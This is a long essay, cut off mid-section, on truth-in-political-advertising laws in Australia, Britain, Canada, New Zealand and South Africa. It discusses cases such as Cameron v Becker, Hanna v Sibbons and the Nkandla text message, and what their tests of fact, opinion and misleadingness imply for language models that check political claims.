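# What rulings on false political advertising imply for AI systems that judge political claims

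## What the laws forbid, and when a language model faces the same question

During the 2024 by-election in the South Australian seat of Dunstan, a Liberal Party post said "SA Labor's new GP patient tax is bad news for our health system". The state's electoral commissioner ruled on the post, and the party's account published a withdrawal less than an hour before the polls closed, according to AAP's *Utterly remarkable intervention on eve of by-election*. Suppose a voter in Adelaide had pasted the sentence into a chatbot and asked whether it was true.

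A truth-in-political-advertising law forbids certain false or misleading statements in election advertising. South Australia has had one since 1985 and the Australian Capital Territory, the small jurisdiction around Canberra, since 2020. Most democracies have a much narrower law or none. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from very large amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary prose. Anyone can now ask one the question the commissioner had to decide, but the commissioner had a statute to apply, a complainant, an advertiser who could respond and a government lawyer to consult, while the chatbot has only the sentence it is asked about and whatever it can look up.

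### Where each law draws the line

Section 113 of South Australia's Electoral Act makes it an offence to authorise, cause or permit the publication of an electoral advertisement containing "a statement purporting to be a statement of fact" if that statement is "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent". The statement can be about any subject, such as a tax, a hospital or an opponent's record. *Trust in the electoral system*, a chapter by a committee of the Parliament of Australia, lists billboards, leaflets, broadcast spots and social media posts as covered, and newspaper articles and statements of opinion as not covered. The maximum fine is $5,000 for a person and $25,000 for a corporate body. People have a defence if they took no part in deciding the content and could not reasonably have known it was wrong. A candidate who wrote the advertisement cannot use this defence, even if they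 sincerely believed what it said.

The Australian Capital Territory's law uses the same key words. According to the electoral commission's *Frequently asked questions* (Elections ACT, 2023), an advertisement breaks the law only if it contains electoral matter and a purported statement of fact that is both inaccurate and misleading to a material extent.

British law is much older and covers much less. Section 106 of the *Representation of the People Act 1983*, which descends from an amendment of 1895, prohibits only a "false statement of fact in relation to the candidate's personal character or conduct". A person who made such a statement has a defence if they can show that they honestly believed it on reasonable grounds. A knowing breach can void an election and bar the offender from elected office for three years. But the courts have not extended the rule to purely political falsehoods.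 In *Watkins v Woolas*, the only case in which a court has found a breach in a parliamentary election, the judges held that the Victorian Parliament had left those to the good sense of voters. A 2024 interim report on these laws, commissioned by Australia's Susan McKinnon Foundation, describes the case and cites scholars who call the section little known and under-enforced.

Australian federal law prohibits misleading material about casting a vote, but not misleading political argument in general. *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports how Jeff Pope, the federal electoral commissioner, explained this limit to a parliamentary committee in October 2026. The commission could stop a deepfake, a realistic fabricated video or recording, in which a senior member of the government gives false instructions for filling in the ballot paper. It could not stop the deepfakes an MP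 asked about, in which the prime minister hands a bag of cash to someone dodgy or bites the head off a puppy.

Other legislatures have made the offence depend on the speaker's state of mind. New Zealand's section 199A applies to people who try to sway a vote by publishing a statement they know to be "false in a material particular". According to the foundation, it applies only on election day and the two days before. Canada also requires the speaker to know the claim is false, but its law covers only a few subjects. As the foundation described it in 2024, section 91 of the Canada Elections Act covers false claims that a candidate has committed an offence, and false claims about matters such as a candidate's citizenship, education or professional qualifications. An Ontario court struck down an earlier version in 2021 because it did not require the speaker to know that the claim was false,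 and Parliament then added that requirement. Canada amended the wider Act again in June 2026 (Government of Canada, 2026). Ohio punished false statements made knowingly or recklessly until 2014, when a federal district court struck the law down on free-speech grounds. An appeals court upheld that ruling in 2016.

Some places have no rule on the truth of campaign claims. New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, is one of them, and it votes in 2027. A petition with 31,537 signatures forced its parliament to debate a law like South Australia's, but neither major party committed to one, according to The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026).

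Whether an official may act against the "GP patient tax" line depends on the jurisdiction, although the line is equally accurate or inaccurate in all of them. It breaches South Australian law. It is lawful in Britain because it concerns a party's policy rather than anyone's personal character. It falls outside Canada's list of subjects, and Australian federal law does not cover it because it does not tell anyone how to vote. A New Zealand prosecutor would have to prove that the party knew the claim was false and that the claim appeared within a three-day window.

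The voter with the chatbot asked only about accuracy, but the legal standards that a model's designer could borrow also differ on other points. The South Australian wording is the closest match because it applies to policy claims and depends mainly on the statement itself. Laws against knowing falsehood fit less well because a model that reads one sentence usually has no evidence of what the author knew.

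### The federal law of 1984 and the bill of 2024

Australia briefly had a federal law broader than South Australia's. It was an offence to print, distribute or broadcast an election advertisement containing any statement that was untrue, or that was misleading or deceptive or likely to be so. Parliament of Australia dates the amendment that introduced it to 1983 and the Susan McKinnon Foundation to 1984, but both say Parliament repealed it in 1984. According to the foundation, it lasted eight months.

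A parliamentary committee had called for the repeal that August. Its members worried about legislative interference, the line between facts, predictions and opinions, the burden on publishers, and rivals misusing interim injunctions (temporary court orders that could halt an advertisement before anyone had decided whether it was false). These are good objections to the 1984 law as written. A statement could break it if it was untrue in some trivial respect, or if it was accurate but likely to mislead.

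Section 113 came the following year, and its wording answers some of the same objections. It covers only purported statements of fact. The statement must be both inaccurate and misleading, whereas the federal law required only one of the two, and the fault must be material. People who had no part in the content have a defence, which gives publishers some protection. It is still difficult to tell a fact from a prediction, and the South Australian commission and courts have dealt with that problem ever since.

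The federal government tried again four decades later. On 18 November 2024 it introduced a bill to forbid the authorisation of electoral matter that was "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent", South Australia's phrase. According to the bill's official record, Parliament of Australia's *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024* (2024), the ban extended to deepfakes. The bill would also have required a notice on digitally created or altered material and set up an Electoral Communications Panel. Brookes, in *Govt’s election deepfake ban to ‘languish’ until 2026*, reported that even if the bill had passed quickly, only the notice requirement could have taken effect in time for the 2025 election. The bill got no further than the motion for its second reading and lapsed when Parliament dissolved on 28 March 2025.

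Accounts differ on why the bill failed. Before the election, the government endorsed the principle but had shelved the bill while it dealt with political donations and spending, according to AAP's *Political truth laws get tick, AI threat to poll pruned*. In May 2025 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, blamed a lack of support from the Coalition, the main conservative opposition, and said he wanted to try again. The Australia Institute (2025), a think tank that campaigns for these laws, called his answer disappointing because Labor had other allies in Parliament. A year later, AAP's *Deepfakes and campaign disinformation in crosshairs* reported that the government had abandoned the bill after citing the Australian Electoral Commission's fear that clashing with parties over their advertising could damage its reputation.

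Pope expressed that fear at a hearing on the 2025 election, saying that commission staff did not want to become "arbiters of truth" and calling the prospect "the start of a spiral", according to AAP's *Let voters be the judge on election lies*. Independent members of Parliament have since tried to draft laws that avoid this objection. Zali Steggall, David Pocock and Kate Chaney introduced an Electoral Communications Bill in July 2025 (Browne, 2025). Steggall's next bill, of June 2026, would give the decisions to a new Independent Political Advertising Standards Board. The board could order corrections, retractions or removals, with penalties of up to $300,000, according to *'Without these laws, our democracy is broken'* (George, 2026).

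Neither attempt had changed the position by October 2026, when Pope described the commission's powers. A federal committee had said in its interim report on the 2025 election that it would leave the question of AI in electoral material for a final report due that November, according to The Southern Wire's *Electoral committee warns of 'assault on democracy'* (2026).

### A South Australian complaint, step by step

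Before the March 2018 state election, the South Australian Liberals published an energy plan that promised household savings and cited modelling by the consultancy ACIL Allen. The modelling did show savings, but the Liberals' own measures accounted for only about $60 to $70 a year of them, and most of the rest would have happened without the plan (InDaily, 2018).

Reggie Martin, the state secretary of the Labor Party, lodged an official complaint. The commission needs information from the complainant rather than a general sense that an advertisement is dishonest. It told the federal committee that many complainants supply too little information or misunderstand what the law covers. The equivalent commission in Canberra expects complainants to identify the disputed element of the advertisement and send detailed evidence against it.

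The commission also asks whoever published the material for a response. The advertiser can produce a source, argue that the words mean something else, or concede. In the energy case, the Liberal leader, Steven Marshall, had conceded the point about the modelling within days of the announcement, well before any ruling.

The commission then sends the matter to the Crown Solicitor's Office, the state government's legal service, for advice on whether to take further action. According to the evidence in Parliament of Australia, the office's solicitors know section 113 well and are on standby almost around the clock during the two-week voting period. The advice is not binding, and the commissioner considers it before forming a view.

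In 2018 the commissioner, Mick Sherry, found a breach. The plan appeared to count measures already in place. Sherry directed the party to publish a retraction and correction by media release, on social media and "in conjunction with the plan wherever it is published". In this field, a retraction is the advertiser's published admission, in set words, that a statement was inaccurate and misleading. The commissioner can also ask for withdrawal, which takes the advertisement out of circulation.

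In the same campaign, Labor Senator Alex Gallacher claimed in a flyer that the Liberals had "a secret plan to cut $557 million" from the state's share of a federal tax. SBS's *SA parties chided for 'misleading' claims* reported that Gallacher retracted the claim using the statute's wording, while Marshall at first declined to withdraw the Liberal comments at issue.

If an advertiser refuses the commissioner's request, the commissioner can ask the Supreme Court to enforce it, according to the Electoral Commission of South Australia's information sheet *Electoral Advertising*. Prosecution for the offence is separate. A Court of Disputed Returns may also void an election if it is satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that misleading advertising affected the result, though no court had done so by the time of the federal committee's report.

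### What a model can answer, and who is asking

A language model can respond to a contested claim in three main ways. In a *fact-check*, the model identifies what the claim asserts, sets out the evidence and reaches a verdict. For the Dunstan post, it would have to establish whether any such tax existed, who would pay it and whether Labor had introduced it. In a *refusal*, the model gives no verdict, though it may suggest consulting the electoral commission or the parties' own sites. A *label* is a short tag on the claim, such as "misleading" or "disputed", with few reasons or none. Abstention differs from refusal because a model that abstains has discussed the claim and reports that the evidence does not allow a verdict.

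A model's label on a political claim is a verdict with most of the reasoning left out, but legislators mostly use the word "label" for something else. South Australia now bans artificially generated electoral advertisements unless they carry a clear label and the people depicted have consented. That label shows how the picture was made, not whether the advertisement is accurate. Ireland has legislated for another kind of label, which a platform could be ordered to display, stating that content is under investigation. That part of the Irish Act had not commenced when the Susan McKinnon Foundation described it in 2024.

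Which response people want depends on the setting. A user in a chat has asked a question and can ask another, so the model can give a fact-check with its reasons and doubts. The advertiser never learns of the exchange and cannot reply, so the model has to look for the advertiser's best evidence itself. If a voter had asked about the Liberal energy plan, a model that checked only that the party had cited independent modelling would have reached the wrong conclusion, because the fault lay in what the modelling attributed to the plan.

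A platform that attaches notes to posts needs a short label that it can apply to many claims. The label appears publicly beside the claim, somewhat like a retraction, and can do similar damage to the advertiser. But the platform chooses the wording, and the advertiser doesn't admit to anything.

The third customer is the campaign, before publication. According to the foundation's interviews, state party directors in South Australia already go through the wording of advertisements with lawyers and the premier, whereas parties in places without such a law generally call in lawyers only for negative advertisements that might be defamatory. A model could do part of this checking, but a refusal to judge would be nearly useless. The campaign wants to know which wording would be ruled against if an opponent complained, and what to write instead. Since section 113 covers only purported statements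 of fact, the easiest fix may be to keep the accusation but rephrase it as an opinion.

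## Statements of fact, opinions and predictions

South Australia's section 113 covers only purported statements of fact, meaning statements that an ordinary reader would take as asserting something checkable, whatever their grammar. Britain's section 106 has the same limit. A campaign can therefore escape section 113 by rephrasing an accusation as an opinion only if an ordinary reader would no longer take it as asserting something checkable. A complaint about a statement outside this limit fails without the official considering whether the statement was accurate.

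Judges took their test for this filter from defamation law, where defendants have long argued that they were only expressing a view.

### A conclusion and the facts under it

On 5 March 2004 Channel Seven in Adelaide broadcast a short promotion for an upcoming episode of the current affairs programme *Today Tonight* about Henry Keogh, whom a jury had convicted in 1995 of murdering his fiancée. The presenter promised "new Keogh facts" and "the evidence they kept to themselves" in front of a picture of Colin Manock, the forensic pathologist who had testified for the prosecution. Manock sued, arguing that viewers would take the promotion to mean he had deliberately concealed evidence. The broadcaster pleaded fair comment, a defence that protects honest opinions on matters of public interest, even foolish or offensive ones.

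In *Channel Seven Adelaide Pty Ltd v Manock* (2007), Chief Justice Gleeson of the High Court of Australia set two conditions for the defence of fair comment. The audience must be able to recognise the words as comment and identify the facts on which the comment rests. The conditions are connected, because people recognise an opinion more easily when they can see its basis. The speaker need not state the facts if they are well known or if the publication points to them clearly enough. Channel Seven's defence failed before trial because the broadcaster had given viewers a damaging conclusion and promised them the facts in a later programme.

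Three other judges went through the promotion sentence by sentence and treated most of it as statements of fact. New facts either had or had not emerged in the Keogh case, and the same was true of whether Manock had kept evidence to himself. Whether the evidence "changed from one Court to the next" could be settled by comparing the two records. The judges hesitated only over the line about data, dates and documents "that don't add up", because adding things up suggests evaluation. Justice Kirby dissented, and Foster (2007), in *HCA on fair comment in defamation*, wrote that the judges disagreed about whether the promotion had sufficiently identified the facts behind the alleged comments.

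The test depends on how an ordinary reasonable viewer would understand the words, which makes it difficult for short advertisements to pass. A television viewer hears the words once and cannot go back over them. Gleeson acknowledged that a defence of fair comment is sometimes unpromising for brief advertisements, because the impact they aim for is difficult to reconcile with making an allegation recognisable as comment. The same applies to campaign posters and text messages, since advertisers with less room are more likely to state the conclusion and leave out the facts.

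The same word can be a statement of fact or a comment, depending on whether the speaker gives the facts behind it. The British judgment *Spiller and another v Joseph and others* repeats an example from a New South Wales case. Someone who says only that a man's conduct was dishonourable is making a statement of fact, but someone who first lists particular things he did is stating facts and then commenting on them. Although "dishonourable" looks like a pure value judgment, a reader who gets the word alone will assume that the speaker knows of something the man did. With the list, the reader can disagree with the description.

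Canadian law is more generous to political speakers than Australian law. According to Canadian Media Lawyers' *WIC Radio Ltd v Simpson*, words that look like statements of fact may count as comment, particularly when the language is "loose, figurative or hyperbolic" and the setting is political debate. Australian courts also consider the setting, but a speaker who gives no facts runs a greater risk in Australia.

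Whether an accusation reads as fact or opinion depends on the rest of the leaflet, which users usually leave out when they paste the accusation into a chatbot. A careful model would look for the original advertisement, or ask for it, before saying whether the accusation is a statement of fact or an opinion.

### "Soft on crime"

Before the 2010 South Australian election, Labor distributed four sets of leaflets describing the candidate Hanna as soft on crime, drugs and hoons (reckless drivers). It printed excerpts from Hanna's speeches in parliament next to the accusation, and used one to show that Hanna had opposed longer prison terms for violent offenders. Hanna challenged the election result in the Court of Disputed Returns and argued that Labor had left out the point of the speech, which was that the longer terms would not substantially change the crime rate.

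In *Hanna v Sibbons*, Justice Vanstone applied the reasoning from *Manock* and ruled against Hanna. She found that his real dispute was with the conclusion Labor drew from the speeches. Readers could see the quotations and decide whether they justified the label "soft on crime". Anyone who suspected that Labor had cut something important could look up the speech in Hansard, the official parliamentary record. The label was therefore an opinion based on facts that readers could identify, and section 113 did not apply.

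The result might have been different if Labor had printed "soft on crime" on a poster with nothing beside it. Voters could have taken the phrase to mean that Hanna had done something specific, such as voting to shorten sentences, without being able to tell what. This is uncertain because the phrase is such an overused political insult that many voters would discount it wherever they saw it.

The ruling's weak point is its reliance on Hansard. Few householders who receive a leaflet will look up a parliamentary speech, and Hanna's complaint was that the excerpts gave them no reason to. A model with access to the record can read the whole speech in seconds and report the reason Hanna gave for opposing the longer terms. That would have met most of his complaint without anyone having to rule on whether he was soft on crime.

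Labor in Canberra lost a complaint in 2024 over another advertisement about an opponent's words. According to Ng (2025), in *Submission to the Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election*, the party claimed that Leanne Castley, the Liberal deputy leader, had said "women should definitely not be allowed abortions". Castley had only opposed making abortions readily available on request. Hanna had disputed Labor's interpretation of his speeches, but in Castley's case the attribution itself was wrong, so a reader who trusted it had no sound basis for any opinion.

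Some parties already set out their advertisements the way the *Manock* test favours. Labor's secretary in Canberra told Ng that almost every advertisement the party issued in 2024 included quotes and sources. The campaign director of Independents for Canberra, a smaller party, said it would, for example, print a claim that the government was letting Indigenous people down above figures on incarceration and other outcomes. A reader can check those figures and still blame someone other than the government.

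### Promises and forecasts

In the 2002 South Australian election, a candidate issued advertisements and how-to-vote cards (leaflets showing supporters how to fill in the ballot) denying that the candidate would ever contemplate supporting a Labor government. The election produced a hung parliament, and the candidate then backed a minority Labor government. According to Ng's summary of *Featherston v Tully*, the Supreme Court found no breach because the denial was mainly a statement of future intentions and was not misleading when the candidate issued it.

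The second of those reasons is easy to overlook. A promise contains little about the future that anyone can check, but it does imply that the speaker currently means to keep it. If the candidate had already agreed terms with Labor when the cards went to the printer, the denial would have been untrue that day. Evidence of that sort is rare. When a voter asks a model about a broken promise, the model can usually establish what the candidate said and later did, but it will normally have to abstain on whether the candidate was lying.

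Claims about an opponent's plans need different treatment because the speaker is not describing their own intentions. In April 2021 the South Australian Liberals distributed flyers warning that Labor's plan to extend the O-Bahn, Adelaide's guided busway, would require demolishing dozens of properties. The warning was in the future tense, but it implied that Labor already had such a plan, and there was no evidence that it did. The electoral commissioner found the material inaccurate and misleading to a material extent and asked for corrections.

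The Dunstan post about the "GP patient tax" had a similar structure. Calling something "bad news for our health system" is an opinion. But the Liberals put a checkable claim in the subject of the sentence, that Labor had introduced a new tax on patients. A reader or model that looks only at the verb will miss it. The Liberals' 2018 energy plan also contained a forecast, since nobody could yet know what households would save. But what the modelling attributed to the party's own measures was already written down and could be checked.

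A model should not skip checking a sentence just because it contains "will" or "bad". It should first identify what must be true now for the sentence to make sense. For a forecast, that usually means the plan or policy it concerns, any figures the speaker cites, and what the source of those figures concluded. The forecast itself remains uncertain, but the model can list what it depends on.

### Ten judges and one text message

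On 19 March 2014 South Africa's Public Protector, an official who investigates misconduct in government, released her report on building work at President Jacob Zuma's private home at Nkandla. Officials had approved about R28 million for security measures there in 2009, and within a year the estimate had passed R130 million. The day after the report came out, the opposition Democratic Alliance (DA) sent nearly 1.6 million voters in Gauteng province a text message: "The Nkandla report shows how Zuma stole your money to build his R246m home."

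Zuma's party, the African National Congress (ANC), went to court under a section of the Electoral Act that forbids publishing "false information" to influence an election. The High Court ruled that the message was an opinion. The Electoral Court unanimously ruled that it was a false statement of fact and ordered the DA to text a retraction to everyone who had received the original message. The dispute ended in the Constitutional Court of South Africa, where seven of the ten judges found for the DA but did not agree on why (*Democratic Alliance v African National Congress and Another*, 2015).

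The evidence was largely undisputed. The DA accepted that the Public Protector had never found that Zuma stole money. She had found that the spending was excessive, that it involved a misappropriation of public funds, and that the president had tacitly accepted the work and "unduly benefited" from it. The judges disagreed mainly about how a voter would have understood "shows how Zuma stole".

Justice Zondo, writing for three judges, took the phrase as a report of a finding. He relied on an older case about a newspaper poster that read "How Dr Yutar misled the Court". The judges in that case compared it to a poster reading "How A murdered B", which means that A murdered B and that the details are inside. Zondo reasoned that an ordinary reader would likewise assume that a report could not show how Zuma stole money without concluding that he had. Hardly any voters could have read a report released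 the day before, and the DA included none of its findings in the message, although Zondo thought there was room for three or four. Without those findings, the message read as fact. Zondo also considered it false, because the most serious criticism of Zuma that he could find in the report was a failure to ask questions and intervene. He would have read the message differently had it begun "An analysis of the Nkandla Report shows".

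This reading needs a particular kind of reader, one who treats a text message as complete in itself and takes "shows" to mean "finds".

Five judges held, in the joint judgment of Justices Cameron, Froneman and Khampepe, that the DA had interpreted the report. They relied on a distinction in the defamation cases between a claim that rests only on the writer's authority and one that refers the reader to another source. The DA had referred readers to a report that was easy for the public to find and was at the centre of a major news story. The judges held that it did not matter that the message listed none of the findings, and that "shows how" could mean "demonstrates" as easily as "states". Because they found that the Act did not cover the message, they declined to decide whether it was false.

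They too had to assume something about readers, namely that a reasonable voter would recognise the DA's sentence as the DA's own view of a document. But they also had a legal reason to lean that way. Breaking this section can bring up to ten years in prison, and South African courts read criminal prohibitions narrowly, resolving doubt in favour of the person who faces punishment.

Justice Van der Westhuizen, with Justice Madlanga, thought the argument over fact and opinion a "red herring". He accepted that some statements are plainly factual and others plainly opinions, but saw a continuum between them with no clear dividing line. The claim that a government "ruined our economy", for example, sounds factual but is mostly an assessment of its policies. He preferred to ask whether a statement describes a readily falsifiable state of affairs and poses a real danger of misleading voters. The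 closer a statement comes to pure opinion, the more exaggeration a court should allow. He placed "stole" somewhere between "terrible" and "died", read it broadly enough to include misappropriation, and concluded that the message was not false. His conclusion depends on letting a campaign use the word this broadly, because the DA would lose on his approach too if "stole" had to mean theft as a criminal court understands it.

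Three judges called the message false, two said it was not, and five left the question open. The headlines did not reflect this split. Bulawayo24's *SA's Constitutional Court agrees that Zuma is a 'thief'* (2015) presented a ruling about the scope of a statute as a finding about the president. The DA's statement, *Nkandla SMS judgment a victory for freedom of speech* (2015), was more careful and celebrated the right to hold robust opinions. The ANC also said the judgment vindicated its view of the message, according to BusinessTech's *ANC slams “Zuma stole your money” SMS verdict*.

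A chatbot that answers "that is an opinion" invites the same misreading. A user who dislikes Zuma will think the claim has passed a check, when nobody has checked it yet.

### Judging the base and showing the inference

The rulings suggest that a model handling such claims should separate the checkable factual basis from the inference the speaker draws. It should judge the basis against the evidence and present the inference as open to dispute, with the considerations on each side. If the speaker offers no factual basis, the model should note this and then look for one.

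The base of the Nkandla message is what the Public Protector found. A model can report her findings about the spending and Zuma's benefit from it, and add that she did not find that he stole. It should separately check what the R246 million figure covers, since that is also a factual claim. The inference is that "stole" is a fair word for what she described. Some people will think it fair for a president who accepted improvements to his home at public expense, while others will reserve it for someone who knowingly took the money. This answer would have been useful to a voter in 2014 without requiring the model to side with Zondo or Cameron.

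The procedure works less well when the underlying facts are true but the inference from them is strained. Channel Seven's lawyers eventually supplied nine pages of facts to support its alleged comment on Manock, claiming that his investigation was inadequate and his evidence inaccurate. Even if every item was correct, a model applying the procedure mechanically would be unfair to Manock, because it would confirm the errors and describe "he deliberately concealed evidence" as a contestable reading of them. Gleeson held that nobody could honestly reach that conclusion from those facts, because mistakes, however many, are not evidence of concealment.

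"Concealed" describes an act that either took place or did not, so even though it looks like an inference, it belongs in the factual base and needs its own evidence. The same is true of "has a secret plan" and "took a bribe". "Soft on crime" is an inference, because once the speeches and votes are known there is no further event to discover.

Even so, a model should not accept an evaluation merely because the quotation it rests on is accurate. In Hanna's case, it could confirm that he opposed the longer sentences and give his reason. It could add that opposing one measure as ineffective is weak support for the general charge that he is soft, unless his other votes also support it. An American dispute over whether a vote for a health-care law was a vote for "taxpayer-funded abortion" calls for similar treatment. The model says how strongly the facts support the evaluation, and the user can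 still disagree with the evaluation itself.

Defamation law sets a very low minimum standard for inferences. Gleeson asked what an honest person could say on the facts, "however opinionated or prejudiced" that person might be, and the Canadian test is much the same. This is a sensible minimum for deciding who has to pay damages, but a voter who asks a chatbot about a leaflet wants to know more than whether a prejudiced person could honestly have written it.

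The court cases also show two problems with testing a model by having it label sentences as fact or opinion and comparing its answers with a key. The New South Wales example shows that "his conduct was dishonourable" has no correct label until the tester supplies the surrounding text. And if the key followed the outcome of the Nkandla case, an answer would count as wrong even though it agreed with three judges of the Constitutional Court and the whole Electoral Court.

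A better test would present the same accusation alone, then beside accurate quotations, then beside an invented one, and check whether the model's treatment of it changes as it should. The test could also score whether the model identifies the right factual basis for the accusation, which a single mark for "fact" or "opinion" does not show. This skill is distinct from overall accuracy, because a model that can reproduce every finding in the Nkandla report can still wrongly declare an opinion false, or let a factual claim through because it came with an adjective.

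### Accusations in disguise

Van der Westhuizen objected to the line between fact and opinion mainly because campaigns can manipulate it. He imagined one party telling voters that "in our opinion" the government will be closing polling stations tomorrow, so they should not waste their time voting, and another announcing that its medical experts think a candidate will die in three weeks. If opinions are exempt, a party can make a lie lawful by adding two or three words at the front. It could do the same by citing a source. For example, it might claim that the Nkandla report "shows how Zuma is now living in Costa Rica" and say that it was merely interpreting a document.

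Defenders of the distinction can answer that advertisers cannot escape the rule just by rewording a statement of fact. The test is what an ordinary reader would understand, and the High Court of Australia, quoting an older case, said the "mere form of words" does not decide the matter. A voter who reads that polling stations will close tomorrow will understand it as a fact, whatever phrase comes before it. To be protected, a campaign has to print or clearly identify the facts behind its conclusion, as Labor did with Hanna's speeches. Even an advertiser who does this only to gain protection gives readers a way to judge the conclusion.

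That answer is weaker when the source is a long document that nobody has read. Van der Westhuizen noted that an advertiser might exploit a source's length or complexity without expecting the audience to open it. Five of his colleagues accepted a bare reference to a report that was one day old. The High Court of Australia asks whether the audience can identify the facts well enough to see that they are reading a comment on them. The Nkandla message would have been harder to defend under that test, though the publicity around the report might have been enough to meet it.

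A model is in a better position than a court to handle mixed statements, because it does not have to classify the whole sentence as fact or opinion. A judge has to decide whether the Act applies before anyone can be punished or ordered to retract. The model can answer the factual part and discuss the rest, so an advertiser gains nothing by adding "in our opinion". If the polling stations will be open tomorrow, the model can say so. It can also consult the long report. The joint judgment resolved doubts in favour of "opinion" because a violation could lead to prison, a reason that does not apply to a chatbot's answer. A platform that labels posts in public has more reason for restraint than a chatbot does.

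The model can also abuse the distinction. Replying "That is a matter of opinion" is an easy way to avoid an awkward question, and it can be a refusal that looks like an answer. A user who asks whether Zuma stole public money and gets only that reply does not learn what the Public Protector found. Van der Westhuizen's sliding scale avoids this because every statement gets some scrutiny, but it leaves more to the judge's discretion. Somebody has to decide how broadly "stole" can be read, and a model that reads the word broadly when the opposition uses it has to do the same when the government does.

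## Inaccurate, misleading, and misleading to a material extent

South Australia's section 113 can apply only to statements of fact, and such a statement breaks the law only if it is inaccurate, misleading, and misleading to a material extent. These requirements are separate, though they are easy to read as simply "false" because most of the advertisements that courts and commissioners have ruled against had all three faults. A misprinted date can be inaccurate without misleading anyone, and an accurate figure can mislead if the advertiser leaves out where it came from. A claim can also be both inaccurate and misleading about a difference too small for a voter to care about.

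### Comparing a claim with its source

In 1993 Labor ran a television advertisement in South Australia about the Liberals' plans for schools. It said that, according to the Liberals, "any school" with fewer than 300 students would face closure, and that the state had 363 such schools. The source was a radio interview in which a Liberal spokesman named Lucas ruled out closing 200 schools. He expected a few very small schools to keep closing whichever party governed, but said the Liberals were "not going to be looking at schools with three hundred students in them".

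According to The Australia Institute's *Truth in political advertising* (2024), a court fined Labor's state secretary, Cameron, over the advertisement, and he appealed. In *Cameron v Becker* (1995), the Supreme Court of South Australia took "inaccurate" to mean simply incorrect, and tested the advertisement by comparing it with the interview. Justice Olsson found the two "patently inconsistent" and called the advertisement a gross distortion of what Lucas had said. The court upheld the conviction and rejected Cameron's argument that section 113 was unconstitutional.

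Labor's claim was fairly easy for the judges to check because it was about a policy the Liberals had supposedly *stated*. The judges needed to know only what Lucas had said, and did not have to predict how many schools a Liberal government would close. The advertisement would have misreported the interview even if the Liberals had gone on to close a hundred schools.

Cameron also argued that he had genuinely understood Lucas to mean that any school below 300 students might close. A very literal reading of the interview gives him some support, since Lucas never gave a minimum size and a school with 299 students is below 300. The court held that this was not a reasonable interpretation. Lucas had spoken of a small number of very small schools, and 363 schools is not a small number. A model that searches a transcript for an outright contradiction could make the same mistake and report that Lucas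 had left the question open.

Labor's 2024 advertisement in Canberra about Leanne Castley failed the same kind of comparison, because it presented her objection to making abortions readily available on request as support for a ban. The difference was also material, because a voter who favours some limits on abortion may strongly oppose a ban. Of the few complaints from that election that party figures described to Ng, the commissioner upheld only this one.

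Both Labor advertisements got the speaker, the subject and the rough direction of the speaker's position right, but removed its limits. Labor changed "a small number" of schools to "any school" and dropped "readily" from Castley's position. A model checking an attributed statement therefore has to compare its strength with the original's, including how many people or places each covers and how certain the speaker was. If it checks only whether the source broadly supports the claim, it could pass both advertisements.

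The date of publication also matters. In 2014 Premier Jay Weatherill told his Facebook followers that, thanks to a new code of conduct, shoppers could "rest assured" that eggs accredited in South Australia as free-range really were free-range. The code had not yet taken effect, and the commission required the Labor Party to correct the post and publish a retraction, according to Ng. Once the code was in force, the same sentence might have been accurate. A model that judges old claims by today's facts can accept one that was inaccurate when published, or reject one that was accurate.

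### "Thanks to preferences"

During the 1997 state election, the Liberals placed an advertisement in *The Advertiser*, an Adelaide newspaper. In it, they said that a vote for Labor would make its leader, Mike Rann, premier, and that "thanks to preferences" a vote for an independent or for the Democrats, a smaller party, would do the same.

South Australians rank the candidates on their ballot paper. If no candidate has a majority, officials eliminate the one with the fewest votes and pass each of those ballots to the voter's next choice. A vote for an independent can therefore end up with Labor or the Liberals, depending on which the voter ranked higher.

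In *King v Electoral Commissioner* (1998), Justice Prior found the advertisement inaccurate because a vote for an independent or a Democrat did not give anyone Rann as premier. He separately found it misleading because it gave the impression that preferences "will automatically flow to Labor", when they depend on what each voter chooses. Rann described the claim as untrue in the Susan McKinnon Foundation's *Truth in Political Advertising report Interview Summaries* (2024). But it was partly true, since some people who voted for independents or Democrats would have ranked Labor next, and this partial truth probably made it persuasive.

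A judge can decide whether a statement is inaccurate by comparing it with the facts. To decide whether it is misleading, the judge also has to ask whether it is likely to lead a reader into an error of thought, judgment or conduct. The likely error in *King* was that someone who preferred the local independent but did not want Rann as premier might vote Liberal, without realising that they could rank the independent first and the Liberal second.

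A model asked about this advertisement could correctly answer that preferences do not always go to Labor. It would help the user more by explaining that their own vote follows the order in which they rank the candidates. To do that, the model has to work out what someone reading the advertisement is likely to get wrong, which it cannot learn by checking the advertisement's wording against a source.

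### Accurate words that leave something out

Section 113 seems to exempt half-truths, because it requires a statement to be both inaccurate and misleading. An advertiser could present facts that are each correct, leave out the one that changes their meaning, and argue that nothing in the advertisement was inaccurate.

The commissioner has partly closed this gap by considering what an advertisement conveys as well as its literal words. The modelling behind the Liberals' 2018 energy plan showed savings, but a household would have read the plan as a promise that the party's own measures would produce them. That implied claim was incorrect, so the plan was inaccurate as well as misleading.

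A half-truth can also depend on the choice of starting year. In 2021 Peter Malinauskas, then Labor opposition leader, claimed that the government was "secretly planning to cut even more doctors and nurses". The words "even more" imply that it had already made cuts. Ng reports Auditor-General's figures showing that public hospitals had fewer nurses in 2020 than in 2019, but no fewer than in 2018. They had no fewer doctors than in either year. The commissioner found a breach. If Malinauskas had written only that there were fewer nurses in 2020 than in 2019, the statement would have been accurate, and a complaint about the missing 2018 figure would probably have failed.

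In *Hanna v Sibbons*, Labor's leaflets omitted Hanna's reason for opposing longer prison terms. The omission did not count against Labor because the court treated the description "soft on crime" as an opinion. Section 113 covers an omission only when it makes a stated or implied factual claim wrong.

A model can go further and supply the missing fact even if nothing in the advertisement is incorrect. But every claim leaves something out, and a model that always adds context will bury its users in qualifications. Its choice of context can also favour one side. The South Australian cases suggest a workable limit, which is to mention an omitted fact only if it would change the conclusion the advertiser wants the reader to draw. The Liberals wanted households to credit their plan with the savings, so the model should say where the savings came from. Labor wanted voters to think Hanna indifferent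 to violent crime, so the model should give his reason for opposing longer sentences. To test whether a model catches half-truths, a tester would have to check that it names the missing fact, since it could call an advertisement "misleading" by guesswork.

### How large the error has to be

Australian courts had already interpreted the word "material" in other areas of law. In *Dela Cruz*, a 1992 migration case, three federal judges explained that a false detail is material if it is "of moment or of significance" rather than trivial or inconsequential.

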